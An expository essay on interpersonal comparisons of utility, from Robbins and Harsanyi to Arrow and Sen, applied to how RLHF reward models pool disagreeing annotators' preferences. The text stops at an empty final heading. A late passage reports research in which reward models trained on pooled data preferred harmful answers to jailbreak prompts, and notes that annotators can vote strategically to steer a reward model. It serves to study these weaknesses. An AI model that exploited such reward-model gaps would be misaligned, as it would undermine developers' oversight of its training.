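# Comparing utility between people, and pooling many people's preferences in AI training

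## Robbins's objection to comparing one person's utility with another's

Suppose a government takes £1,000 in tax from a rich person and gives it to a poor one. Anyone who thinks the transfer does more good than harm has judged that the poor person's gain is larger than the rich person's loss. Economists call this an interpersonal comparison of utility, where "utility" is a number assigned to each outcome, higher for outcomes the person prefers. Most public decisions help some people and harm others, so the same question arises for most of them. In the 1930s the British economist Lionel Robbins argued that no science can establish such a comparison, and economists and philosophers have disputed the claim ever since.

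The same question arises in the training of AI systems such as chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers show two answers to the same request to annotators, people paid or invited to judge the system's outputs, and each annotator picks the better answer. The developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, a learned function that scores any answer (a formula called the Bradley–Terry model links scores to choices). They then train the AI system to produce answers that score highly. But annotators disagree. One may want a blunt answer to a medical question while another wants a cautious one, yet the reward model gives each answer a single score. The trained system will suit one of them better than the other, which raises the question of how the training weighed one annotator's gain against the other's loss.

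### Ordinal and cardinal utility, levels and differences

A utility function is ordinal if only the order of its numbers means anything. If Ann prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her preferences, and so do 100, 2 and 1. In a cardinal utility function, the sizes of the differences also mean something for that one person. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2024), asks the reader to rank three situations: the present one, the same situation plus a bite from a harmless ant, and a plunge into boiling water. Everybody ranks them in that order, but the ranking doesn't show that the second step down is enormously bigger than the first.

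How could anyone observe the size of a step? John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory, found a way in the 1940s, using choices between gambles. The economist John Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, gives the algebra. Say that a move from A to A′ raises Ann's utility by more than a move from B to B′ does:

U(A′) − U(A) > U(B′) − U(B)

Carry the negative terms across and halve both sides:

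½U(A′) + ½U(B) > ½U(B′) + ½U(A)

The left side is now the value to Ann of a coin toss between A′ and B, and the right side is the value to her of a coin toss between B′ and A. So her choice between the two coin tosses reveals which of the two differences is larger. But her choices never reveal a zero or a unit, because adding a constant to all of Ann's numbers, or multiplying them all by the same positive constant, gives new numbers that fit her behaviour equally well. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise measure the same temperatures with different zeros and units.

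Between people, a level comparison is a judgement of who is better off, and a difference comparison is a judgement of who gains or loses more from a change. Harsanyi's example is a spare ticket to a Mozart concert. Giving it to the friend who would enjoy the concert most requires a difference comparison, and that friend may well already be the happiest. Difference comparisons require cardinal utility, because if we can compare Ann's gains with Bob's, we can also compare two of Ann's gains with each other by comparing each with Bob's. Someone who believes only in ordinal utility can therefore accept level comparisons but must reject difference comparisons.

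### What Robbins argued

Robbins was head of economics at the London School of Economics when he published his *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932). Its last chapter attacks a popular argument for redistribution. The argument starts from the law of diminishing marginal utility, which holds that the more one has of anything, the less one values a further unit of it. Applying this law to income, it concludes that a further pound is worth less to a rich man than to a poor man, so a transfer from the first to the second raises total utility, provided it does not much affect production. Robbins thought this plausible at first sight but wrong, because the law describes how one person ranks the uses of his own means. The law applies to one man at different incomes, so it does not justify the argument's comparison between a rich man and a poor one.

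Robbins argued that no evidence could settle whether one person gets more satisfaction than another. He compared two disagreements. If you and I differ over whether A prefers one good to another at given prices, we can ask A, or offer him the choice and watch. If we differ over whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than B gets from £2,000, asking doesn't help, since each may sincerely report that he gets more. A cannot observe B's mind by introspection, and a blood test would not measure satisfaction. Robbins granted that people make such comparisons daily, but they make them so differently in different times and places that he took the assumptions behind them to be conventions. He imagined a visitor from another civilisation who insists that members of his own caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower one. We could call the claim hateful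 and say that it leads to civil strife, but we could not refute it, "any more than we could show that we were right".

Drakopoulos (1989), in *The Historical Perspective of the Problem of Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, traces the doubt back before Robbins to William Stanley Jevons, who in 1871 saw no means of making the comparison, and to Vilfredo Pareto, who held that two people's satisfactions are different kinds of quantity and cannot be added. Drakopoulos's history also lends some support to the point about convention, because Alfred Marshall and Francis Edgeworth compared people differently and neither had a measurement that could settle the disagreement. Marshall, the leading English economist of his day, assumed that a pound's worth of satisfaction means far more to an ordinary poor man than to an ordinary rich one. Edgeworth, his contemporary, believed that some people have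 a greater capacity for happiness than others, and rejected progressive taxation for that reason.

Critics replied that Robbins had set the bar for science too high. Andrea Scarantino's *On the Role of Values in Economic Science* collects their objections. Lindley Fraser wrote in 1932 that all judgements about social relations are uncertain and that economics, as a social study, has to accept this. Terence Hutchison proposed in 1938 to make the comparison testable by defining it through people's observable reactions to stimuli. Like the blood test, Hutchison's definition makes something measurable but leaves open whether that thing is satisfaction. Fraser's point is harder to dismiss, and Ng's example strengthens it. Most people would agree that your preference for an ant bite over boiling water is at least a hundred times as strong as a stranger's preference for no ant bite. Ng argues that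 comparisons can be difficult in close cases without being impossible in principle. That seems right, but Robbins could reply that our confidence in the factor of a hundred rests on the belief that other people are built roughly as we are, which the visitor with the caste system denies.

Robbins's reasoning also has a gap. He concluded that comparisons of utility between people are normative because no test can settle them, but a claim can be untestable and still be a claim of fact. Scarantino notes that the *Essay* mostly treats the assumption of comparability as a convention, whereas by the preface to the second edition, in 1935, Robbins was calling it a judgement of value.

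### What Robbins did not say

Robbins never asked anyone to stop making these comparisons. He was willing to treat people as equally capable of satisfaction, so long as nobody presented this as a finding. In a footnote in the *Essay*, he wrote that being told he was exactly as capable of satisfaction as his neighbour "fills me with unutterable fury", but that he would readily agree that it was convenient to assume so.

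Robbins restated his objection more patiently in 1938, after Roy Harrod, an Oxford economist, complained that on Robbins's principles the economist as adviser would be "completely stultified". Robbins began his short reply, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (reprinted in 1997), by calling the practical implications of their differences "very slender". Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes* quotes the main passages. Robbins described his own politics as "provisional utilitarianism" and thought that political calculations that fail to treat people as if they were equal are, in most cases, "morally revolting". He asked only that economists state their assumption by saying that if people have equal capacity for satisfaction, then the transfer increases social welfare. He wrote that the justification for this assumption "is more ethical than scientific".

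Many later writers remember Robbins as having declared comparisons of utility between people meaningless. Mises Wire corrects them, and the correction carries some weight because the site belongs to the Austrian school of economics, which rejects such comparisons and might have liked to keep Robbins as an ally. The misreading is understandable, because the *Essay* contains the unqualified sentence "There is no way of comparing the satisfactions of different people."

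### Economics without comparisons

Many economists took the stricter lesson and looked for a welfare economics that needs no comparisons between people. They could use the Pareto criterion, which counts a change as an improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Ng finds the criterion compelling but points out that it decides few cases. If Xander is better off in one outcome and Yasmin in the other, the criterion ranks neither outcome higher. It gives no ranking even when a change makes a few very rich people slightly richer and nearly everyone else much poorer.

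In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, both former members of Robbins's circle in London, tried to extend the Pareto criterion. Under their test, a change passes if the gainers could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually pay. Scarantino recounts two objections. Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that a change and its reversal can both pass the test. Ian Little argued in 1950 that recommending a change because it passes is already a value judgement. Little's objection seems the deeper one, because if no one pays the compensation, whoever recommends the change has decided that the losers' loss matters less than the others' gain. In 1959 Robbins described the effort spent on the whole literature as "largely wasted".

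### Ann and Bob

In a small example, Ann and Bob must live with one of two options, X or Y. Ann's utility is 10 for X and 4 for Y. Bob's is 2 for X and 7 for Y. The totals are 12 for X and 11 for Y, so X wins. If we double Bob's numbers to 4 and 14, he still makes every choice exactly as before, including choices between gambles, because the unit of his utility was arbitrary. But the totals become 14 for X and 18 for Y, so Y wins.

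Nothing about Ann, Bob or the options has changed. The verdict depends on how many units of Ann's utility one unit of Bob's counts as. If that number is *w*, X wins when 10 + 2*w* is greater than 4 + 7*w*, that is, when *w* is below 1.2. Under X, Ann gains 6 of her units and Bob loses 5 of his, so comparing the gain with the loss requires a value for *w*. That value can't be found by observing Ann's or Bob's choices. Anyone who adds the raw numbers is setting *w* to 1, whether or not they realize it.

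### Arrow's theorem and Sen's diagnosis

One might hope to avoid the exchange rate by throwing the numbers away and working from rankings alone, as voting rules do. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this route has a price. His theorem belongs to social choice theory, the study of rules that turn many people's preferences into one ranking or decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* lists what he required of such a rule, in substance as follows:

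- It always produces an ordering of the options, never a cycle.
- It can handle any preferences that people might have.
- If everyone prefers X to Y, it ranks X above Y.
- There is no one person whose strict preferences it always follows.
- Its ranking of X against Y depends only on how people rank those two, whatever they think of other options.

No rule meets all five conditions when a finite group of two or more people ranks three or more options. Majority voting, for example, fails because it can produce a cycle. Suppose one voter ranks X over Y over Z, another ranks Y over Z over X, and a third ranks Z over X over Y. Majorities of two to one then prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

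Amartya Sen showed in 1970 how much Arrow's result depends on leaving out comparisons between people. He proved that replacing rankings with cardinal utilities does not help by itself. Arrow's last condition allows a rule choosing between X and Y to use only Ann's 10 and 4 and Bob's 2 and 7. If the zeros and units are arbitrary, we can subtract 4 from Ann's numbers and divide by 6, which gives 1 and 0, and subtract 2 from Bob's and divide by 5, which gives 0 and 1. Any other numbers in the same order can be rescaled to the same ones and zeros. The rule can therefore use only who prefers which option, which is the information Arrow started with.

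The impossibility no longer holds once ut
ilities can be compared between people. If differences in utility are comparable, the sum of utilities satisfies all the conditions, restated for utilities. If levels of utility are comparable, so does maximin, the rule associated with the philosopher John Rawls, which ranks options by how well the worst-off person does. Another rule multiplies people's utilities, each measured upwards from an agreed zero, such as what that person would get if the group failed to agree. The table applies all three rules to Ann and Bob, with the score for X before the score for Y.

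| Rule | Original numbers | Bob's numbers doubled | 10 added to Bob's numbers | What the rule needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | X (12 to 11) | Y (14 to 18) | X (22 to 21) | Comparable differences |
| Maximin | Y (2 to 4) | Tie (4 to 4) | X (10 to 4) | Comparable levels |
| Product | Y (20 to 28) | Y (40 to 56) | X (120 to 68) | An agreed zero for each person, but no common unit |

The product rule comes closest to avoiding a comparison between people. It compares proportional gains, so it favors Y, which multiplies Bob's utility by 3.5, over X, which multiplies Ann's by only 2.5. The units cancel out of these ratios, but the ratios still depend on where zero is set, so whoever chooses Bob's zero point can change the result.

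Comparisons can also be useful without being exact. Sen asked whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome could have outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. He expected everyone to say no without hesitation, even though no one could give an exact rate for exchanging Nero's utility with theirs. He proposed using a range of rates and accepting a conclusion when it holds at every rate in the range. If *w* is between 0.5 and 1.1, X is better for Ann and Bob taken together. If *w* could be as high as 2, we can't conclude which option is better. Robbins could still ask where the range comes from. Harsanyi answered that we estimate it by imagining ourselves in Bob's position with Bob's tastes.

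## Harsanyi's reply: judging from another person's position

Harsanyi argued that an impartial person would rank societies by average utility, and he proved that a few modest conditions on social choices lead to a weighted sum of utilities. Neither result shows how much Bob's utility counts against Ann's. Harsanyi relied on a third idea for that comparison, and it is the only one of the three that answers Robbins. The idea is that a single function gives anyone's utility from their circumstances and their psychology.

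### The impartial observer

A rich man who favours low taxes may simply be looking after himself. In a two-page paper of 1953, Harsanyi proposed that the man's preference would count as moral if he chose without knowing which position in society would be his. Harsanyi took this to mean that he has an equal chance of landing in every position, so each society is a gamble. If he follows von Neumann and Morgenstern's rules for choosing between gambles, he multiplies the utility of each position by its probability, adds up the results, and picks the society with the highest total. Because the probabilities are equal, that total is the average utility. *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics* (Mongin, 2001) sets out a reconstruction of the argument.

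In the earlier example, Ann's utility was 10 under X and 4 under Y, and Bob's was 2 and 7. An observer with an even chance of being either of them values X at 6 and Y at 5.5, so he picks X. But doubling Bob's numbers makes the observer pick Y, just as it reversed the totals, so he needs a common scale before he can take an average. He can get one only by ranking four prospects (being Ann under X, being Ann under Y, being Bob under X, and being Bob under Y) and gambles between them. One person's choices between gambles give one scale with one unit, so these four numbers would be comparable. But the comparison between Ann and Bob depends on the observer's view of what it is like to be each of them.

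In 1955 Harsanyi required the observer to judge each person's position by that person's own tastes. If Bob loves opera and the observer loathes it, a seat at the opera still counts as good for Bob. The economist William Vickrey had published a similar argument in 1945, but Vickrey's observer keeps his own tastes and is ignorant only of his income.

Mongin doubts that ignorance of one's position justifies assuming an equal chance of being anyone. Someone who knows nothing about his position might refuse to assign any probabilities, as Rawls recommended, or might assign unequal ones. Harsanyi could defend equal chances as a way of giving everyone's interests the same weight, which is a more convincing reason than ignorance. But then equal treatment is a moral premise of his argument, so he can't also present it as a result.

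### The aggregation theorem

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), Harsanyi reached a sum of utilities without an imaginary observer. He assumed three things:

- Each person's preferences between gambles obey the axioms of expected utility theory, so that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities (the cardinal numbers derived from choices between gambles) represent them.
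- The social ranking of gambles obeys the same axioms.
- If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good socially, and if it is also better for someone, it is socially better.

It follows that the social ranking can be represented by

W = Σ aᵢUᵢ

where W is social value, Uᵢ is person i's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility and aᵢ is a positive weight.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, show why with pieces of fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so on each person's scale a banana has utility 1 and a coconut 0. Ann's utility for an apple is *p*, and Bob's for a strawberry is *q*. Now compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the other, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and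 Bob a strawberry. Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut in both tosses, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. The tosses are equally good for each of them and therefore equally good socially. If two coconuts have a social value of 0, then

½W(apple, strawberry) = ½W(apple, coconut) + ½W(coconut, strawberry)

The halves cancel, so the social value of the pair is the sum of two separate values. To Ann, an apple is as good as a probability *p* of a banana and otherwise a coconut. As Bob gets a coconut in either case, W(apple, coconut) must be *p* times W(banana, coconut). The same reasoning applies to Bob's strawberry. If we write *a* for W(banana, coconut) and *b* for W(coconut, banana), then

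W(apple, strawberry) = *ap* + *bq*

The weight *a* is the social value of giving Ann the only banana, and *b* is the value of giving it to Bob. Harsanyi's premises don't determine which is larger, even though both people's scales run from 0 to 1. The ratio *b*/*a* is the exchange rate *w* from the choice between X and Y. We can remove the weights from the formula by choosing a different unit for each person, but choosing those units is the same as choosing the weights.

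The philosopher John Broome, as Nebel summarises him, goes further. He concludes that when we judge whether a benefit to Ann counts for more than a benefit to Bob, that judgement itself provides the comparison of their well-being. Robbins could have agreed, since he thought such comparisons were more ethical than scientific.

Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to Harsanyi's premise that the expected utility axioms apply to society. Suppose it is equally good to give an indivisible prize to Ann or to Bob. The axioms imply that tossing a coin for it is no better than handing it to Ann, yet the toss seems fairer. Another difficulty is that Harsanyi's gambles have known probabilities, while people making real decisions often disagree about the odds. Mongin and Pivato (2018) stress that neither of his theorems extends well to the standard theory for such cases, in which people have their own probabilities.

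### One function for everybody

If everyone had the same tastes, Ann could work out Bob's utility by asking what hers would be in his place. As tastes differ, Harsanyi proposed an extended utility function:

Uᵢ(Aᵢ) = V(Aᵢ, Rᵢ)

Aᵢ is person i's position, meaning the economic and other resources he has. Rᵢ lists the psychological traits that explain his tastes, which come from his genes, education and experience. V represents the psychological laws that determine how much utility a person with those traits gets from that position. V is the same for everyone because Harsanyi defined R to include everything that makes people's utility functions differ. If two people with the same R got different utilities from the same position, R would be missing a trait.

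Robbins's imaginary visitor would now have to name the trait that gives his own caste ten times as much satisfaction and explain how it works. Robbins could still reply that nobody can observe satisfaction, so two versions of V might fit everything people do but differ on the factor of ten.

Harsanyi admitted that we know very little about V, so each of us has to rely on a personal estimate. We should expect significant errors, especially about people from a very different culture or social background. But he held that a comparison can easily be mistaken without being meaningless. He is right if there is a fact for the estimate to get wrong, but Robbins's followers doubted that there is one.

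Harsanyi also thought comparison might fail altogether in some cases. Suppose some people claim to get great enjoyment from a very esoteric form of abstract art that does not move him, despite his best efforts to understand it. He may be unable to tell whether they really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves. He thought that few moral or political decisions depend on such cases, because most concern ordinary goods and "the ordinary pleasures and calamities of human life". This is plausible for decisions about hunger and illness, but less so for disputes about religion or culture.

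The economist Kenneth Arrow had already discussed such judgements, which he called "extended sympathy", such as the judgement that it is better to be Ann under X than Bob under Y. Arrow treated V as ordinal and used it only to compare levels. Harsanyi treated V as cardinal, which means that level comparisons also make it possible to compare differences. Suppose Ann in one situation is exactly as well off as Bob in another, and they are also equally well off in a second, happier pair of situations. Ann's gain between her two situations then equals Bob's gain between his. This fixes the conversion rate between their units, just as the freezing and boiling points of water are enough to convert Celsius into Fahrenheit.

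Mongin questions whether V is the same for everyone. He adapts a fable by La Fontaine, in which a rich, worried banker would rather be a poor, light-hearted shoemaker, while the shoemaker would rather be the banker. Both may know all the facts and all the laws of psychology, and still prefer different lives. If V is a set of psychological laws about how much satisfaction people get, it is the same for everyone, but no choice reveals it. If it describes an observer's preferences between lives, his choices could reveal it, but another observer's V may differ. This seems a more serious problem for Harsanyi than our ignorance of psychology, because better psychology would not remove it.

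### Do gambles measure welfare?

Sen and the economist John Weymark accepted, for the sake of argument, that social value is a sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, but asked why anyone should treat those utilities as measures of welfare. The utilities rank outcomes correctly for each person, but so do their square roots. Suppose Ann's and Bob's welfare levels are the square roots of their utilities, which would mean that both like taking risks with their welfare. Total welfare is then about 4.58 under X and 4.65 under Y, so Y now has the higher total, although neither person's choices would change.

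Harsanyi replied that Sen was prepared to choose policies by adding up these utilities while refusing to call them welfare, which he called a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves (2016), in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, finds that Harsanyi missed Sen's point, but she defends him on other grounds. She imagines people moving cubic packages who ask whether a package "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide. Everyone knows which of two cubes is bigger, but ordinary usage doesn't settle whether "twice as big" refers to the side, the face or the volume. Greaves suggests that, before decision theory, it was similarly unsettled what it meant for one gain in well-being to be twice another. On this view, Harsanyi gave the phrase a precise meaning where it had none before, so he can't be accused of getting its meaning wrong.

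Greaves rejects the alternative of measuring happiness by counting the distinguishable steps between two states. She points out that many steps need not add up to an important difference, whereas the risks worth taking for an outcome do bear on its importance. Her view must also fit Ng's example, in which a plunge into boiling water seems obviously much worse than an ant bite before anyone mentions gambles. It does fit, because any sensible attitude to risk would also make the plunge far worse. Ordinary judgement is too rough to decide between von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities and, say, a slightly curved version of them.

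Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) answer Sen differently, by starting from a separate measure of well-being and adding axioms that make it agree with von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. Greaves objects that this presupposes an independent measure, whose existence is in doubt. But she accepts the separate criticism that Harsanyi's theorem leaves the weights open. Her defence concerns how the numbers are spaced on Ann's scale and on Bob's, and it doesn't determine the exchange rate between the two scales.

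### Empathy and sympathy

In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* (2014), the legal scholar Matthew Adler argues that an observer often can't put himself in another person's place, even in principle. In his example, Sue Dean, born in 1980, has to compare a possible life of Cleopatra with a possible life of Shakespeare. On Harsanyi's account, she asks which life she would rather have. But a person born in the first century BC would not have been Sue Dean, so she is ranking impossible situations.

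Adler considers several solutions. Sue could ignore the traits she cannot possibly have, but some of them may matter to how well the life goes, and she may hardly be able to imagine the rest. She could pretend to be Cleopatra, as an actor does, but people often want things in fiction that they would not want in life. Or she could forget who she is, but then she would lack information that a well-considered preference requires.

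Mongin suggests another way for Harsanyi to avoid the problem, in which the observer imagines being subject to the causes that gave Bob his preferences, but not being Bob. Adler replies that this leaves out anything that affects well-being without shaping preferences, such as a mild health problem. This reply seems weak against Harsanyi's own formula, which treats health as part of the position A and not of the traits R. Adler also objects that a preference between two lives need not reflect the welfare in them, and the formula does not avoid this objection. An observer may prefer, on moral grounds, to be a wrongdoer who goes to prison rather than one who escapes punishment, even though the prisoner may be worse off.

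Adler's remedy is to replace empathy with sympathy, meaning care for a person for that person's own sake. Sue can't be Cleopatra, but she can care about her and ask whether Cleopatra would do better to die of a snakebite or to spend her life in a Roman prison. This works well for comparing two possible lives of one person, but not for comparing two people, because Sue can't care exclusively about Cleopatra and exclusively about Shakespeare at the same time. Adler therefore asks her to judge directly which of them is better off. He lets observers disagree, and treats agreement among well-informed ones as substantial evidence. His account removes the puzzle about identity, but to compare Ann with Bob it starts from the judgement that Robbins questioned.

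### Fixing a common unit by rule

Someone who distrusts both empathy and sympathy might set the exchange rate by a rule. Relative utilitarianism gives each person's worst option 0 and their best 1, and keeps the relative spacing of the others. We then add up each option's scores across people. Doubling Bob's original numbers makes no difference, because the rescaling cancels it.

If X and Y are the only options, Ann's numbers become 1 and 0, Bob's become 0 and 1, and the result is a tie. Adding an option Z with utility 5 for Ann and −3 for Bob doubles Bob's range from 5 to 10, so his gain from Y counts for half as much and X beats Y by 1.5 to 1. If Z instead has utility −2 for Ann and 4 for Bob, Ann's range doubles and Y wins by 1.5 to 1. Z comes last both times, but its utilities determine whether X or Y wins, which breaks Arrow's condition about other options. The rule also counts everyone's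 stakes as equal, so a person who might lose a leg and a person choosing an ice cream would both have a range of 1.

In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) investigate which common units are possible. They look for a change that can be described without mentioning anyone's preferences and that adds the same amount to everyone's utility, whatever the starting point. If an extra pound always added 1 to each person's utility, the pound would be such a unit. They prove that a planner must add up the utilities if he meets Arrow's other conditions, treats people alike, and uses only differences measured in the common unit.

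Gambles for money show how much depends on the unit. Suppose the prizes are £0, £100 and £1,000, with utilities of 0, 5 and 10 for Ann and 0, 1 and 10 for Bob. There are several candidates:

- **Move one percentage point of probability from £0 to £1,000.** This adds 0.1 to both people's expected utility, so their numbers count equally. The result is relative utilitarianism.
- **Move one percentage point from £0 to £100.** This adds 0.05 for Ann but only 0.01 for Bob. To make the two gains equal, Bob's numbers must count five times as much as Ann's. The result is a Harsanyi sum with unequal weights.
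- **Raise the chance of every prize above £0 by a tenth, and lower the chance of £0 to match.** This raises both people's expected utility by a tenth, and so adds the same amount to its logarithm. Adding logarithms gives the same ranking as multiplying the utilities, so the result is the product rule, or Nash product, with the worst prize as zero.

Caradonna and Raines prove that if a population's preferences over such gambles vary enough, the only other possibilities are combinations of these. A combination is a sum of terms of the form (1/*c*) ln(*c*Uᵢ + *b*ᵢ), where Uᵢ is measured from the worst prize. If every *b*ᵢ is 0, this gives the Nash product, and as *c* approaches 0, it gives the same ranking as a weighted sum with weights 1/*b*ᵢ.

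The result partly supports Harsanyi against Sen and Weymark, since it rules out adding the square roots of everyone's utilities because they have no common unit. But it doesn't show that the admissible numbers measure welfare, and Caradonna and Raines don't claim that they do. It also doesn't determine which unit to use. Moving probability to £100 instead of £1,000 multiplies Bob's weight by five, and they conclude that choosing between such units takes further economic or ethical judgement. Sometimes no common unit exists. If X and Y are the only options, every shift of probability that raises Ann's utility lowers Bob's, so no shift can add the same amount to both.

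## How a reward model weighs one annotator against another

Fitting a reward model puts annotators' preferences in a common unit, which developers seldom choose deliberately. The unit comes from the formula that links scores to choices and from the set of answers developers ask annotators to compare.

### From choices to scores

Under the Bradley–Terry model, an annotator chooses answer *y* over answer *y′* with probability

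P(y chosen over y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Here r(y) is the score of answer *y*. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Developers fit the model by adjusting the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out that this treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth.

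If one annotator judged the same pair many times, the scores would partly reflect how strongly they preferred one response, because larger differences in utility push the probability of a choice closer to 0 or 1 (*ResponseRank*, 2025). Pooling different annotators' choices breaks this link. If *y* beats *y′* in 80% of comparisons, the fitted lead is ln 4, about 1.4, whether every annotator mildly favours *y* and picks it four times in five, or 80% of annotators always pick *y* and the other 20% always pick *y′*.

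### Why pooled choices produce a Borda count

Take a single request and let each possible answer have any score at all. At the best fit, no small change in r(y) makes the observed choices more probable, so the derivative with respect to r(y) is zero. This gives

average over z of P(y chosen over z) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z))

where *z* runs over the answers that developers set against *y*, weighted by how often they do so. The left side is the Borda count of *y*, its average win rate. The right side is an increasing function of r(y), and it is the same function for every answer. So whichever answer has the higher Borda count also has the higher score.

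Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) applied the result to RLHF and worked out what it implies when annotators disagree.

They also prove an identity that nearly gives the exchange rate between people. If annotators always choose the answer they like better, an answer's Borda count is the average of its percentile positions in their rankings. So if an answer moves up past a tenth of the alternatives in Ann's ranking and down past a tenth in Bob's, its count stays the same, however much Ann gains and however little Bob loses. Like relative utilitarianism, the Borda count puts everyone on a scale from 0 to 1, but it also discards how far apart the answers are in each person's preferences.

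Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and prefer other content, so the trained chatbot mentions the grant less. The majority gains slightly, while poorer students may never learn how they could afford college. Saying that this lowers average utility requires the comparison between people that Robbins questioned, though few would hesitate to make it. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

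The Borda count can also favour an answer that nobody likes much. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) contains an example in which three equally large groups judge summaries. The first group values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second group reverses these values, and the third values the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The medium summary gets the highest Borda count, even though its average value is 1 and the long and short ones each average 1.33.

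The Borda count averages over rival answers, so it breaks Arrow's condition that the ranking of two options should not depend on the others. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, raising one answer's share of the comparisons from 2% to 4% reverses the ranking of two others, even with unlimited data. They also examined 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center opinion surveys, using utilities estimated from the responses. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 of the questions, and the winner for 136. Developers therefore partly decide whose preferences prevail when they choose which answers to show annotators. Near-duplicate answers can distort the ranking for the same reason. Annotators can also influence the result by voting against their own preferences. A student who wants the chatbot to mention the Pell Grant can help that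 answer by voting against its closest rival, even in comparisons where she prefers the rival.

All this assumes unlimited data and complete freedom in setting scores. A real reward model is a neural network in which changing one answer's score changes many others, so it only approximates the Borda ranking and can even violate a unanimous preference. Some developers also replace split votes with the majority's choice before fitting the model. Halpern and colleagues note that this produces the Copeland rule instead, which ranks answers by how many other answers they beat by majority vote.

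Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of pooling on a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Annotators judged half of its pairs of answers on helpfulness and the other half on harmlessness. The researchers trained one reward model on only the harmlessness comparisons and another on both halves, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a chatbot. The harmlessness-only model preferred the harmful answer for under 4% of these prompts, and the model trained on both halves did so for 25%.

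One remedy is to fit a distribution of scores to each answer, which shows where there is hidden disagreement. Ranking answers by the bottom end of the distribution cut the jailbreak rate from 25% to 13%, with little loss in judging helpfulness. This works well for jailbreaks, but it would be much more contentious as a rule for pooling people's preferences, because it comes close to giving a veto to whoever dislikes an answer most.

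### Consistency looks like intensity

So far the formula has had no place for differences in how reliably people choose. Suppose annotator *i* chooses *y* over *y′* with probability

σ(βᵢ(uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(y′)))

where uᵢ is her utility function and βᵢ measures how consistently her choices follow it. At βᵢ = 0 she tosses a coin, and at a very high βᵢ she almost always picks the answer she prefers. Let Ann have a β of 2 and prefer *y* by 1, while Bob has a β of 1 and prefers *y* by 2. Both pick *y* 88% of the time. No number of further choices would separate them, because choices reveal only the product βᵢuᵢ. We can double Bob's utilities and halve his β without changing anything he does, much as we could rescale his utilities for gambles.

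Anyone who uses the same β for everyone is therefore making a difference comparison, because they assume that equally consistent choices reveal equally strong preferences. There is little reason to believe this. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that annotators differ in reliability. A doctor comparing two medical answers may choose consistently because she spots the errors, while a patient may choose erratically even though far more depends on the answer for him. Greaves's objection to measuring happiness in distinguishable steps also applies here, since reliably telling two answers apart does not make the difference between them important.

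Even if everyone does have the same β, win rates can hide which answer is better on average. Let β be 5 and let all utilities lie between 0 and 1. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer *y′* by 0.10 and 20% prefer *y* by 0.92. Members of the larger group pick *y* with probability σ(−0.5), or 38%, and members of the smaller group with probability σ(4.6), or 99%. The win rate of *y* is

0.8 × 0.378 + 0.2 × 0.990 ≈ 0.50

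and its lead in average utility is

0.2 × 0.92 − 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.104

If we swap *y* and *y′* in everyone's preferences, the win rate is still about one half, but *y′* now has the higher average utility, by the same 0.104. (A gap of 0.916 instead of 0.92 would make the tie almost exact.) Someone who sees only the win rate can't tell which of the two populations produced it.

If we also drop the assumption that everyone has the same β, the first population's choices no longer determine whether *y* has the higher average utility either. The 20% might have a β of 46 and prefer *y* by only 0.10. They would choose as before, since 46 × 0.10 is also 4.6, but *y*'s average utility would now be lower by 0.06.

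The smaller group has so little influence in the original case because σ flattens out. An annotator who already picks *y* 99% of the time can hardly pick it more often, even if she comes to care much more about it. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) calculate the weights for a simplified case, in which utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features and the differences between answers follow a normal distribution. RLHF then recovers a weighted average of people's utility functions. Each person's weight is proportional to the average of p(1 − p), where *p* is the probability that she picks a given answer from a pair. A unit of utility therefore counts least for the people with the clearest preferences, since p(1 − p) is 0.25 for someone who picks each answer half the time and about 0.01 for someone who picks one of them 99% of the time.

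### How much average utility can pooling lose?

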